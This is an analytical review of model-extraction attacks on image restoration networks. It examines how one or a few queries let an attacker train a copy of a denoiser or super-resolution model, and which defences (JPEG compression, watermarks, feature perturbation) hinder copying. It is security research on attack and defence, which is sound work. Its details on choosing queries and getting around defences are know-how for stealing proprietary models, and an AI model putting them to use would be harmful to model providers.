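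A low similarity score does not guarantee variety, however, because opposite patterns cancel out. If half the patches in a picture are (0, 0, 10, 10) and half are (10, 10, 0, 0), the average NCC is about 0, even though there are only two patterns. Ordinary photographs have edges facing in all directions, so their averages should also be fairly low. The ten printed scores range from 0.31 to 0.78, which looks high for the standard formula. Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli may have used a variant, such as the best match over several alignments, and anyone reusing their scores would need to know which formula they used.

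Repetition can also be useful. *Efficient and Training Free Single Image Diffusion Models* treats one picture as a finite dataset of small patches at several scales to generate new pictures with the same mix of patches. This task needs only the original picture's patches, but an attacker needs patches that also represent other people's pictures.

### Sixty-eight queries to one denoiser

In the main experiment, Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli attacked the SCUNet denoiser, using each of the 68 colour photographs in CBSD68 in turn as the single query. The copy passed the threshold of 34.15 dB for 63 of them. The best copies scored above 38.58 dB, an error of less than 3 levels, and came from photographs with high entropy and low patch similarity.

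A random choice from this collection therefore works 93% of the time, so perfect selection could raise the success rate by only 7 percentage points. Selection could still matter to an attacker who wants an error below 3 levels instead of 5. It might also matter more for small queries, because a 128×128 crop can easily contain only sky. With random crops of that size, the average for this victim and collection is only 32.32 dB.

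The 2024 preprint contains only this one test of the scores. For the WACV version, Spingarn and Michaeli added plots for four more combinations of model and dataset: EDSR on DIV2K and SwinIR on Urban100 for super-resolution, Uformer on BSD100 for deblurring, and Restormer on Kodak24 for denoising. They report that copying succeeded in every case where entropy was high and similarity was low, so the pattern is not limited to one victim.

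But success is weak evidence that the scores predict a good query when almost every query succeeds. Suppose ten of the 68 photographs had high entropy and low similarity, and neither score had any effect on the result. There would still be a 44% chance that all ten copies passed. The finding about the best copies is more informative because it concerns how good the copies were, not just whether they passed. Spingarn and Michaeli do not report the correlation between each score and the PSNR, which would be even more informative.

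It is also hard to tell which of the two scores matters. Across the ten photographs with printed scores, entropy and similarity have a correlation of about −0.47. One unusual photograph has both low entropy and low similarity, and without it the correlation is −0.84. Ten hand-picked examples are a small sample, but if the whole collection follows the same pattern, most photographs with high entropy also have low similarity. Separating the effects would take photographs that are high on both scores or low on both.

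They also did not test the scores as a selection rule. They found the pattern by looking at copies they had already made. To show that the pattern helps an attacker, they would have to set the rule in advance, use it to choose queries from a new collection, and compare the resulting copies with copies made from random queries. The main text of the revised paper nevertheless recommends images "with diverse structures that do not contain repeated information".

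### A conflict with the main results

In their main results, Spingarn and Michaeli report an average of 34.13 dB over ten random 320×480 queries for the same victim and collection. This is just below the threshold, which is surprising if 63 of 68 photographs pass.

An average below the threshold requires at least one failure. That is unsurprising, since 5 of the 68 photographs are bad and ten random draws include at least one of them 56% of the time. But the failures must have been large. If nine of the ten copies passed with an average of 36 dB, the tenth must have scored about 17 dB, an error of about 35 levels. Three failures averaging about 30 dB would also produce the reported average, but ten draws would include three or more bad photographs only about 2% of the time.

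So either a bad query can perform very badly, or the two experiments differed in some way that the paper does not mention, such as the size of the queries. If the first explanation is right, the scores may be more useful for avoiding bad queries than for finding the best photograph. An attacker who chose at random among reasonably detailed pictures would do almost as well as one who found the best, but a picture with little detail, such as one of the sky, would do much worse.

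### Noise and colour

Both scores can fail completely on a noisy image. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 25 to a flat grey 8×8 patch raises its entropy from 0 to about 5.4 bits, almost as high as the best of the ten example photographs. Its similarity to other such patches is about 0 because their noise patterns are unrelated. The noisy constant-colour image would therefore have looked like an excellent query on both scores, although it was a poor one.

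Spingarn and Michaeli probably calculated the scores on the clean photographs, since a photograph with that much noise could hardly score as low as 2.51. An attacker who adds the noise also has the clean photographs and can score those. Someone with only noisy photographs would have to clean them with a public denoiser first.

Colour is a separate problem. Spingarn and Michaeli attribute the failure of one SCUNet copy on test pictures to colours missing from its query, a mostly bluish-grey photograph of an aeroplane against clouds. The photograph's entropy of 2.84 and similarity of 0.73 also mark it as a poor query. A copy they made from a zebra photograph whose colours were slightly closer to those of the test pictures did much better.

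If colour is the reason, entropy and similarity may predict success partly because detailed photographs tend to be more colourful. An attacker could query with a black-and-white photograph of a busy street that scores well on both measures and still learn very little about how the victim handles colour. Noise makes the red, green and blue values of each pixel differ a little, but it doesn't produce the strong reds and greens that the copy will later have to process. Neither score depends on overall brightness, so a dark but detailed photograph could also score well and reveal little about how the victim handles bright areas.

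Other models did not behave exactly like SCUNet, but Spingarn and Michaeli say that copying always worked better when the query's image statistics were similar to those of the test pictures. That suggests an attacker would do better to choose a query with statistics similar to the pictures the copy will be used on, instead of looking for the richest image.

### Queries from another collection

The tests with queries from a different collection give some idea of how much matching matters. For EDSR, the four results range from 36.47 to 38.15 dB, so all of them pass the threshold. They are between 0.9 and 3.0 dB lower than the averages for queries from the test collection, so the mismatch increased the pixel error by roughly 10% to 40%. This increase matters to an attacker who wants an exact replica, but much less to one who only wants to pass the threshold.

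The table compares three sources of 320×480 queries for three super-resolution victims. The test images all come from DIV2K, so DIV2K is the matched query source.

| Victim | Query from DIV2K (dB) | Query from BSD100 (dB) | Query from Urban100 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 38.87 | 36.47 | 36.54 |
| SwinIR | 38.47 | 37.88 | 37.72 |
| SRGAN | 35.85 | 36.15 | 33.87 |

Matching the query's statistics helped for EDSR and SwinIR. For SRGAN, a query from BSD100 did slightly better than a matched one, which conflicts with the claim that similar statistics always help. The difference is only 0.3 dB and could be chance. The DIV2K column averages ten draws, but Spingarn and Michaeli do not say how many queries were used for the other two columns.

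Comparing Urban100 with BSD100 gives an indirect test of whether patch similarity matters. Urban100 consists of photographs of buildings, with rows of identical windows and bricks, so its patches probably repeat more than those of BSD100. If repetition made a query bad, Urban100 queries should do worse than BSD100 queries for every victim. They do 2.3 dB worse for SRGAN, but for EDSR and SwinIR the two sources are within 0.2 dB of each other. SRGAN is the only one of the three trained with an adversarial loss, and such victims are generally harder to copy. Repetition may matter only when the victim is hard to copy, but three victims are too few to tell.

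For denoising, the dataset a query came from hardly mattered. Spingarn and Michaeli swapped queries between CBSD68 and Kodak24 for four denoisers, and fidelity averaged about 0.2 dB lower than with matched queries. For SCUNet on CBSD68, a query from Kodak24 scored 34.52 dB, slightly above the 34.13 dB average for queries from CBSD68.

### Training data for super-resolution

Developers choosing training pictures for a restoration model face a related question. In *Rethinking Image Super-Resolution from Training Data Perspectives*, Ohtani, Tadokoro and colleagues (2024) tested whether super-resolution models train better on pictures with more in them. They used an automatic segmentation model to count the regions in each ImageNet photograph and kept only the photographs with at least a given number. They trained HAT, a super-resolution network with attention, on these photographs and measured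 its task performance on Urban100 and on Manga109, a collection of Japanese comics.

| Minimum number of regions | Training images | Urban100 (dB) | Manga109 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 28.41 | 32.88 |
| 100 | 259,000 | 28.51 | 32.90 |
| 150 | 86,000 | 28.36 | 32.83 |

Keeping the busiest fifth of the photographs improved the model by 0.10 dB on one test set and 0.02 dB on the other. A stricter filter made the model worse than no filter, possibly because it left only 86,000 images. Ohtani and colleagues applied the 100-region filter to LSDIR, a collection of high-resolution photographs, and found gains of 0.01 to 0.08 dB on five test sets. These gains are small, but the filter removed well over half of each collection. Neither comparison includes a random subset of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the choice of images.

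The effect is in the same direction as the results for SCUNet, but its size is weak evidence about extraction. In a training set of 259,000 photographs, other pictures can supply whatever one picture lacks. An attacker with a single query has no others, so a poor choice should do much more harm. Detailed pictures may also help an attacker more than a developer, because their unpredictable detail makes a developer's targets noisier.

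Image quality had a much larger effect than the number of regions. When Ohtani and colleagues compressed the training photographs in another collection to JPEG quality 75, the score on Urban100 fell from 27.93 to 27.39 dB, and at quality 50 it fell to 25.04 dB. Compression probably affects queries differently, because a developer uses the compressed photographs as targets, so the model learns to reproduce the damage. An attacker who sends a compressed photograph still gets the victim's true output for that input. The main risk is that the query contains blocky patterns rare in the pictures the copy will process later.

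### Copying a classifier from one photograph

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, ran an experiment closer to extraction. They cut a single picture into many crops, then rotated, stretched and recoloured them. A trained classifier, the victim, labelled each crop with class probabilities, and they trained a copy on the labelled crops. The table gives the copy's accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The victims scored 95.4% and 78.1%.

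| Source picture | Pixels (millions) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4.9 | 69.3 | 19.5 |
| Space, from the Hubble telescope | 4.8 | 88.2 | 39.7 |
| Bridge | 1.1 | 92.2 | 57.9 |
| City | 4.9 | 93.1 | 64.9 |
| Animals | 2.8 | 93.3 | 66.1 |

Content mattered more than size here. The bridge picture has less than a quarter as many pixels as the space picture but gave an accuracy 18 points higher on CIFAR-100. The choice of picture also mattered more for the harder task. Accuracies from the three ordinary pictures differed by at most about 1 point on CIFAR-10 but by up to 8 points on CIFAR-100.

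Asano and Saeed then tried 23 more pictures and found that accuracy roughly followed the size of the JPEG file, which explained a little over 40% of the variation on CIFAR-100. File size resembles patch entropy because both count the bits needed to store a picture. Its advantage is that it depends on how the pixels are arranged, so a smooth gradient gives a small file even though its patch entropy can be at the maximum. But noise, the worst source in the table, also gives large files, so file size can mislead an attacker as entropy can.

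They also report that crops from the city picture worked better than crops from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but this comparison appears to use two different victims. With the same victim and copy design, and after 20 passes of training, crops from the city picture gave 34.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 27.3%, 36.1% and 39.4% for crops from 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The city picture has about as many pixels as 21 ImageNet photographs of the average size reported by Ohtani and colleagues, and its result falls between those for 10 and 100 photographs. A dense picture therefore seems to work about as well as the same area of ordinary photographs. The large differences come from sources that are much emptier than these.

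This attack uses a single picture but a very large number of queries, because the victim has to label every altered crop. The copy also has to recognise objects that appear nowhere in the picture. A copied denoiser does not, so a sparse picture probably does less harm in restoration.

Asano and Saeed add that the same link with density did not appear in earlier work where a network learned visual features from a single picture, without a trained model to imitate. They conclude that the two kinds of learning probably work differently. The best picture may therefore depend on what the network has to learn, so a score that works for copying a classifier or one denoiser would need to be tested separately on other restoration tasks.

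## When one query is not enough

A single query can fail in more than one way. Most obviously, it may show the victim model's response to only one blur or one direction of rain, even if the photograph is full of detail. Texture scores don't account for this because they compare pictures that all have the same damage.

### Damage that varies from picture to picture

A blind denoiser might estimate the noise level σ of a picture and then multiply each pixel's deviation from its local average by 625 / (625 + σ²). At σ = 25 the multiplier is 0.5, so an attacker who sends one picture with that much noise can train a copy that halves every deviation. The copy would match the victim on that picture, but the victim would keep 96% of each deviation at σ = 5 and only 17% at σ = 55. The copy would therefore erase detail from cleaner pictures and leave noise in noisier ones. Sending a larger picture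 wouldn't correct this, because all its patches would have the same noise level.

Spingarn and Michaeli expected something similar and suggested that a copy might learn to remove only the kind of blur in its one example. They repeated the single-query experiments with damage that varied between pictures. The table gives fidelity for some of the victims, by query size.

| Task | Victim | Test pictures | 128×128 (dB) | 320×480 (dB) | 512×512 (dB) |
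|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution | SwinIR | DIV2K | 25.58 | 35.16 | 39.39 or 44.45 |
| Super-resolution | EDSR | Urban100 | 25.56 | 31.11 | 38.07 |
| Denoising | SwinIR | Kodak24 | 28.88 | 31.47 | 36.46 |
| Motion deblurring | Restormer | YOLO, blurred | 32.22 | 34.28 | 37.01 |
| Rain removal | Restormer | Rain100L | 29.16 | 32.08 | 35.91 |
| Rain removal | Restormer | Rain100H | 26.54 | 27.23 | 28.99 |

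The full blind results cover 37 combinations of victim and test set. With a 128×128-pixel query, none passes the threshold of 34.15 dB. With a 320×480 query, four pass, compared with 24 of 27 when the damage was fixed. With a 512×512 query, 16 of 25 pass.

Heavy rain was the hardest case. On Rain100H, the pixel error of the Restormer copy fell only from 12 levels to 9 as the query grew to sixteen times its original area. On Rain100L, which has lighter rain, it fell from 9 to 4. Spingarn and Michaeli count both as successes in their text, but the Rain100H copy does not meet their own threshold at any query size.

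The two versions of the paper give different figures for several blind results. Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli originally reported 44.45 dB for SwinIR with the largest query and later revised this to 39.39 dB, which still passes. For defocus deblurring with 320×480 queries, the scores for the two victims dropped from 34.89 and 34.85 dB, which pass, to 32.11 and 31.69 dB, which fail. The revised supplement still describes copying in this setting as typically successful.

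Larger queries improved the copies but did not make up for the lack of variety. The revised paper has 14 combinations with results for all three sizes and both kinds of damage, if we leave out SwinIR on Urban100, whose fixed-damage figures are in doubt. Across those 14, varying the damage lowered fidelity by an average of 7.6 dB at 128×128, 6.0 dB at 320×480 and 7.4 dB at 512×512, a loss that more than doubles the pixel error.

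Some copies passed anyway, which is unexpected given the simple denoiser above. The SwinIR copy was trained on a single noise level but averaged 36.46 dB on pictures with levels from 5 to 55. It had the same architecture as the victim, which may have helped it adjust to unfamiliar noise. Spingarn and Michaeli do not give scores by noise level, so the copy could still have made large errors at the extremes.

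Blind super-resolution on DIV2K may also have been an easier test than it looks. Spingarn and Michaeli applied random blur, resampling and noise to the pictures in BSD100 and Urban100. For DIV2K, they used the dataset's "unknown" set and do not say how much its damage varies. If "unknown" means only that the downscaling method is secret, the set is blind as the wider literature uses the term, but it lacks the variation that matters for copying. The scores are consistent with this. With 320×480 queries, switching from fixed to blind damage lowered scores across the five victims by an average of 3.3 dB on DIV2K and 5.2 dB on BSD100, and three of the four passes at that size came from DIV2K.

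### Real damage and more queries

Spingarn and Michaeli also tested what they call severe degradations, which are real and differ drastically between pictures. Examples are camera noise, blur from fast motion, and low resolution in a mix of photographs and cartoons. For these, they used more queries instead of larger ones, keeping each at 128×128 pixels.

| Task | Victim | Pictures | 1 query (dB) | 10 (dB) | 20 (dB) | All (dB) |
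|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion deblurring | Restormer | GoPro | 22.35 | 24.56 | 28.31 | 31.59 |
| Defocus deblurring | Uformer | DPDD | 26.54 | 28.56 | 29.09 | 35.15 |
| Denoising | DnCNN-B | RN15 | 25.69 | 27.56 | 34.82 | 36.55 |
| Denoising | SwinIR | Real3 and Real9 | 26.66 | 28.49 | 29.87 | 32.59 |
| Super-resolution | SRGAN | RealSRset | 22.38 | 26.57 | 32.54 | 38.54 |

Of the 16 combinations tested, none passes with 1 or 10 queries, two pass with 20, and ten pass with all the available pictures. The supplement's text reports success for three denoisers with a single example, but its table lists them at 25.69, 27.11 and 29.54 dB.

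Fidelity rose by an average of 2.2 dB from 1 query to 10 and by another 2.8 dB from 10 to 20, so returns had not begun to diminish by 20 queries. That would make sense if each new query contained damage missing from the earlier ones.

"All" refers to different training splits depending on the dataset. Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli explain that for the small datasets, they trained on every image except one and tested on that one, so those scores depend heavily on which image was left out. For GoPro, they set aside 50 images and trained on 1,050.

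Even with 1,050 queries, the GoPro copy of Restormer differed from the victim by 6.7 levels. *Knowledge Distillation for Image Restoration* (2025) lists Restormer's own score on GoPro as 32.92 dB, an error of 5.8 levels. The copy's error relative to Restormer was therefore larger than Restormer's error relative to the ground truth, although the two figures come from different papers and probably different selections of pictures. The same paper reports 31.91 dB for a compressed network with less than a seventh of Restormer's weights. The network's developers had far better access than an attacker would, but the result suggests that a copy doesn't need Restormer's full size to deblur these pictures well.

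### Pixels, scenes and degradations

An attacker who sends twenty queries instead of one gets more pixels, more scenes and more kinds of damage, and the experiments above do not separate these effects. Twenty 128×128 queries have only slightly more pixels than one 512×512 picture, so comparing the two would help separate the effect of pixel count from the others. However, Spingarn and Michaeli varied query size on one group of collections and the number of queries on another, so their results do not allow a direct comparison.

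For motion deblurring, a single 128×128 query to Restormer gave 32.22 dB on the blurred YOLO pictures and 22.35 dB on GoPro. Because the results differ by almost 10 dB at the same query size, comparing a large YOLO query with many small GoPro queries would mostly measure the difference between the collections.

The number of scenes is also uncertain. RN15, Real3 and Real9 together contain 27 pictures, probably 15, 3 and 9, judging by their names. If so, twenty queries from RN15 must include more than one crop of at least one picture. GoPro consists of video frames, so many of its 1,050 queries probably show the same places.

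No published experiment appears to hold the number of pixels fixed while varying what the queries contain. A blind denoiser would be the easiest victim for one, because the experimenter can add any amount of noise to any clean photograph. Four sets of queries would be enough, each with sixteen 128×128 crops:

| Source of the crops | Noise | Scenes | Noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | Same for all crops | 1 | 1 |
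| One photograph | Different for each crop | 1 | 16 |
| Sixteen photographs | Same for all crops | 16 | 1 |
| Sixteen photographs | Different for each crop | 16 | 16 |

Comparing the first two rows would show the effect of varied damage, and comparing the first and third would show the effect of varied scenes. The fourth row would show whether the two effects add together. All four copies would need the same architecture and number of weight updates. The experimenter should repeat the test with different photographs and report fidelity separately for each noise level.

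Using sixteen crops throughout also keeps the number of full patches equal across comparisons. A 512×512 picture has 214,369 full patches of 50×50 pixels, while sixteen separate 128×128 crops have only 99,856, because more of their pixels lie near an edge. Matching the large picture's number of full patches would take about 34 crops. Comparing one large picture with sixteen small ones would therefore give the large picture an advantage unrelated to variety.

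In *One-Shot Image Restoration*, Pereg (2024) asks a similar question about ordinary training, namely how many patches from one pair of damaged and clean images are enough for deblurring and super-resolution. Extraction needs separate study because the victim's outputs are easier to learn from than clean images, and the copy may have to handle damage that one pair does not contain.

### Victims trained for perceptual quality

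The loss used to train the victim can matter even when the damage is the same. SCUNet and SCUNetG are denoisers with the same design, but the developers trained SCUNet with only a pixel loss and added perceptual and adversarial losses for SCUNetG. Spingarn and Michaeli copied both from one query.

| Test pictures | Query size | SCUNet (dB) | SCUNetG (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBSD68 | 128×128 | 32.32 | 26.12 |
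| CBSD68 | 320×480 | 34.13 | 28.11 |
| Kodak24 | 128×128 | 34.19 | 29.54 |
| Kodak24 | 320×480 | 36.87 | 34.87 |
| Kodak24 | 512×512 | 38.51 | 36.98 |

On CBSD68 with a 320×480 query, the SCUNetG copy has twice the pixel error of the SCUNet copy, about 10 levels compared with 5. SCUNetG was also harder to copy in all five blind comparisons. Like SCUNet and SCUNetG, the two stain-prediction networks differed only in their losses, and they had a similar gap of 6 dB.

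Spingarn and Michaeli suggest that perceptually trained victims respond more erratically to small changes in the input, so the attacker needs more examples. They base this on a theorem by Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*. It concerns the Lipschitz constant of a model, which is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. For any deterministic model, if the degradation destroys information,

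Lipschitz constant ≥ m₁ / √W − m₂

Here W measures the distance between the distribution of the model's pairs of damaged and restored images and that of real pairs of damaged and clean images. The positive constants m₁ and m₂ apply to all models with W below a chosen threshold. As the restored images become both realistic and faithful to their inputs, W approaches zero and the Lipschitz constant grows without limit.

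Suppose that for inputs near 50, a pixel's true value is 0 half the time and 100 half the time. A model trained on squared error returns about 50 for all of these inputs. A deterministic model with realistic outputs must return 0 for some and 100 for others. If it switches between two inputs one level apart, its output changes by 100 levels.

Ohayon and colleagues tested 14 super-resolution models by changing each input pixel by at most one grey level, in the direction that most affected the output. Models with more realistic outputs were generally more sensitive to these changes, although the main plots leave out models far from the trend. In another test, they altered blurry face pictures almost invisibly to make a classifier label the restored faces as female. For GFPGAN, a face restorer with realistic outputs, the share labelled female rose from 63.3% to 72.2%. For a network trained on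 the same data with only a pixel loss, it fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

This is good evidence that perceptually trained models are more sensitive, but sensitivity alone does not make a model hard to copy. The function V(x) = 100x has a Lipschitz constant of 100, yet one output is enough to determine it. A victim model is hard to copy when its output changes in ways that the attacker's examples do not reveal. The theorem gives a minimum steepness and does not measure how complicated the function is.

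Spingarn and Michaeli also don't report how sensitive SCUNet and SCUNetG are, so the explanation remains untested for the pair that best illustrates the effect. Results are mixed across models with different architectures, and the architecture can evidently matter more than the loss. On Urban100 with a fixed degradation, a 320×480 query gave 40.97 dB for BSRGAN, which has perceptual and adversarial losses, but 38.18 dB for SRCNN, which has only a squared-error loss.

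If erratic victims need more examples, a larger query should narrow the gap between the two SCUNets. It did on Kodak24, where the gap shrank from 4.7 dB to 2.0 dB and then to 1.5 dB as the query grew. But a simpler explanation would also fit this result. SCUNetG probably adds more fine texture, and a copy that can't yet predict where the texture goes loses more PSNR than it would with a smoother victim. Measuring both victims' sensitivity and the amount of fine detail in their outputs would help distinguish the two explanations.

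### A copy with the wrong architecture

Guessing the wrong architecture can also make a copy fail. The table compares copies that had the victim's architecture with all 12 mismatched pairs that Spingarn and Michaeli tested. Every copy came from a 320×480 query with a fixed degradation.

| Task | Victim | Copy | Mismatched (dB) | Same design (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution | SRCNN | EDSR | 41.46 | 36.12 |
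| | SRGAN | EDSR | 32.86 | 37.05 |
| | EDSR | SwinIR | 35.05 | 37.98 |
| | EDSR | SRCNN | 31.84 | 37.98 |
| | SwinIR | EDSR | 37.54 | 38.79 |
| | SwinIR | SRCNN | 34.65 | 38.79 |
| | SwinIR | SRGAN | 29.84 | 38.79 |
| Denoising | DnCNN | SwinIR | 35.17 | 36.08 |
| | SwinIR | SCUNet | 34.91 | 38.97 |
| | SwinIR | DnCNN | 31.87 | 38.97 |
| | Restormer | SwinIR | 35.88 | 38.05 |
| | SCUNet | Restormer | 34.86 | 34.13 |

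The design mismatch lowered fidelity in 10 of the 12 pairs, and the average drop across all 12 was 3 dB. The size of the effect is uncertain because the same-design figures are averages over 10 random queries, while the mismatched figures may each come from a single query.

The direction of the mismatch seems to matter. EDSR copied SRCNN, a very small network, better than another SRCNN did, but SRCNN copied EDSR poorly. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design would probably do better with a large network than a small one.

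Unlike varied damage, a wrong architecture is a problem the attacker can address without further queries. The attacker can train several architectures on the same stored output, hold out part of the picture for testing, and choose the one that does best on it. This takes more computing time, and it works less well for blind victim models because the held-out part has much the same damage as the rest. Spingarn and Michaeli did not test mismatched architectures on blind restoration, though a real attacker would often face both problems at once.

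### Diffusion-based and all-in-one victims

The victims in these experiments are mostly convolutional or attention-based networks that always return the same output for a given input. Newer restoration services may use a single model for many kinds of damage, or diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. No published study appears to have tested how many queries it takes to copy either kind of restoration model.

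The closest recent work covers other settings. *RAPID* (2026) studies text-to-image services, where an attacker trains a substitute model on collected prompts and the resulting images. *Defense against Unauthorized Distillation in Image Restoration via Feature Space Perturbation* (2025) covers restoration, but its attacker trains a network to match the victim's internal features, which a customer who only downloads images can't see.

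Random outputs would remove one of the attacker's main advantages, which is that an ordinary victim model always returns the same output for the same input. If a diffusion model generates different hair or brickwork each time, the attacker's training targets contain unpredictable detail, much like the developer's clean photographs. Sending the same picture twice, which is useless against a deterministic victim, would then give new information. This matters more for enlarging a tiny face than for removing light noise, because the model has to generate much more of the missing detail.

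Fidelity would also need a new measure. Suppose a victim's outputs for one picture vary randomly around their average with a standard deviation of 10 levels. A copy that always returns the blurry average is 10 levels away from a typical output, which gives a PSNR of 28.1 dB. A perfect copy that varies in the same way as the victim is 14.1 levels away, because both outputs vary, and its PSNR is only 25.1 dB. The perfect copy would rank below the blurry one, and both would fail the usual threshold. An evaluation would have to compare many outputs for each input.

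Ohayon and colleagues explain why developers might accept this randomness. When the damage destroys information, only a model with random outputs can be both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent with its input.

All-in-one models raise the problem of coverage. ImIR, for example, handles six kinds of damage. Querying such a victim with a noisy photograph shows an attacker how it removes noise, but probably very little about how it removes rain. An attacker who wants all six functions could choose one picture for each, using six queries. With random pictures, each equally likely to have any one of the six kinds, it would take an average of 14.7 queries to get every kind at least once. Deliberate selection would therefore save more than half the queries, even without considering texture. These counts are minimums, because each kind of damage also varies in strength and may occur together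 with others. An attacker who wants only a denoiser could ignore the other kinds of damage.

There is a little evidence from ordinary training that a small, varied set of images can be effective. *Distribution-aware Dataset Distillation for Efficient Image Restoration* (Zheng and Su, 2025) selects a small subset of training pictures by complexity and then adjusts it to resemble the full collection. It reports promising results for several tasks, including all-in-one restoration. But the method selects from and matches the full collection, which an attacker would not have.

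*Comprehensive Evaluation of Nano Banana Pro* tests a general image model on 14 image restoration and enhancement tasks using written instructions. An attacker querying such a model sends a picture and a prompt, and the output may depend on the whole scene. A model that repaints a blurred sign as readable text can't be working only from 50×50 patches, so the number of patches in a picture would be a poor measure of how many examples the attacker has.

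However, an attacker might need fewer queries to copy a restoration model if they started from a public model. The attackers in *RAPID* often take an open-source diffusion model that can already produce realistic images and train it to imitate the victim. With a similar starting point, the copy of a restoration model would have to learn only how the victim differs from the public model.

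## Defences that alter the returned image

The provider controls the image it returns for each query an attacker chooses. If one returned image can be enough to train a copy, the obvious defence is to make each image less useful for training. But honest customers pay for the same images, and altering them could make them less useful to those customers too.

### Confidence scores and pixels

The provider of a classifier can often alter its answers without annoying customers, because many of them want only the most likely label. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes several defences that change the class probabilities, including some that always keep the top label. Its own defence can return probabilities that push the training of the attacker's copy in the wrong direction. If the provider's model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and the copy gives it 0.6, training on 0.7 would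 raise the copy's figure. If the provider returns 0.55 instead, training lowers it, but "cat" is still the top label. The provider can't see the copy, so it trains stand-in models to estimate what the copy would predict.

The same trick requires much more distortion on a pixel. Suppose a restoration model would return 120 and the copy currently returns 110. To push the copy further from 120, the provider has to return less than 110, which changes the customer's pixel by more than 10 levels. With a squared pixel loss, the change always has to exceed the copy's current error, so it can be small only when the copy is already accurate.

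The closest parallel among classifiers is a service that returns only the label. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that altering the label directly damages the product. They tested two defences that left about 99% of the labels unchanged and concluded that no current defence of this kind can stop an attack that uses only labels.

### JPEG compression

Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli tested two simple ways of altering a restored image, using a single query and a fixed degradation. The first was JPEG compression, which divides an image into 8×8 blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern by an amount that depends on a quality setting from 1 to 100. With the usual table of step sizes, JPEG rounds a block's average brightness in steps of 1 level at quality 75, 10 levels at quality 10 and 20 levels at quality 5. It rounds fine patterns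 in larger steps, so the weaker ones disappear.

The table gives the fidelity of some of the copies.

| Victim | Test pictures | No defence (dB) | Heavy compression (dB) | Quality 75 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | BSD100 | 38.85 | 13.54 | 36.92 |
| SwinIR | BSD100 | 38.88 | 24.44 | 36.68 |
| BSRGAN | Urban100 | 42.69 | 12.01 | 36.08 |
| Restormer | CBSD68 | 39.19 | 16.77 | 37.79 |
| SCUNet | Kodak24 | 36.87 | 18.23 | 33.96 |
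| Uformer | BSD, blurred | 45.23 | 18.99 | 43.15 |

In Spingarn and Michaeli's experiments, heavily compressing the returned images prevented every attempt to copy a victim model. The copies' highest score across all 27 combinations of victim and test set was 24.44 dB. But the compression also made the returned images unacceptably low in quality. The exact compression level is unclear because the preprint gives the quality setting as 5 in its text and 10 in its table, and the supplement to the WACV version has the same mismatch.

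JPEG compression at quality 75, a popular setting, lowered the copies' fidelity by 2.1 dB on average, but 21 of the 27 copies still passed the threshold of 34.15 dB, compared with 25 without a defence. These results don't support their statement that the copies at this setting are "often still not very good", or their suggestion that JPEG may be an effective defence against the basic attack. Their table caption, which describes the defence as effective only at a very low quality setting, fits the results better.

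Even 2.1 dB may overstate the effect. The caption gives the query size as 256×256, but 16 of the 27 scores without a defence are identical to the preprint's main results for 320×480 queries. If only the protected copies used the smaller size, part of the drop comes from training on fewer pixels. The copies that Spingarn and Michaeli made from published examples also came fairly close to the victim models, although those files may already have been compressed.

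Copies trained on heavily compressed images did surprisingly badly. Eight of the ten denoising copies scored below about 20 dB, which is what a network would score at the tests' noise level by returning the noisy picture unchanged. Training apparently broke down, since copies that had simply learned to return compressed-looking pictures would have been much closer to the victim's output. Different settings might have prevented this. Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli suggest that an attacker who accounted for the compression could do better, but they did not test this.

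### Visible watermarks

The second defence puts a visible watermark on every returned image. Copies trained on the marked images failed in all 27 combinations, with scores between 10.35 and 27.04 dB. The damage spread beyond the marked area. The BSRGAN copy returned blurry pictures with altered colours, and the Uformer copy seems to have learned the mark and added it to new pictures.

A mark disrupts training because it depends on position in the picture, not on the content. Suppose it brightens a tenth of the pixels by 100 levels, and the copy can't predict which ones from the surrounding pixels. The copy then minimises a squared-error loss by brightening every pixel by 10 levels, which limits its fidelity to 28.1 dB.

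The protection failed once the attacker accounted for the watermark. Fidelity was then 3.0 dB lower on average than without a watermark, and 17 of the 27 copies passed the threshold. Spingarn and Michaeli conclude that visible watermarks do not prevent copying unless they cover a large part of the image, which few paying customers would accept.

A provider could instead mark only free previews and sell clean versions, but an attacker who needs a single pair could then buy one clean image for less than ten cents at 2024 prices.

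### Perturbing internal features

*Defense against Unauthorized Distillation in Image Restoration via Feature Space Perturbation*, by Hu, Zheng and Lyu, describes a defence that leaves the returned image unchanged. It alters copies of the network's features, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next.

The features at one layer form a matrix X, with a row for each position in the picture and a column for each channel. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

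X = UΣVᵀ

U and V contain patterns, and the diagonal of Σ contains the singular values, which are the strengths of those patterns in descending order. The defence multiplies the k largest singular values by a factor h and rebuilds the matrix:

X′ = UΣ′Vᵀ

For example, a matrix with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1) has singular values of about 4.2 and 1.4. Multiplying the larger one by 100 changes the rows to (300, 300) and (1, −1). The victim's next layer still receives the original matrix, X, while anyone training a copy on the features receives the altered one, X′. Hu and colleagues found that the defence needed h to be at least 100 and k to be at least 40% or 60% of the singular values, depending on the task.

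They tested it on super-resolution, low-light enhancement, underwater enhancement, haze removal and rain removal. The victim's own results did not change. They report that the copies lost up to 4 dB in PSNR and 60% to 75% in SSIM. The largest PSNR losses were in super-resolution, where one copy of SwinIR fell from 32.37 to 28.02 dB. In low-light enhancement, several copies lost less than 0.5 dB.

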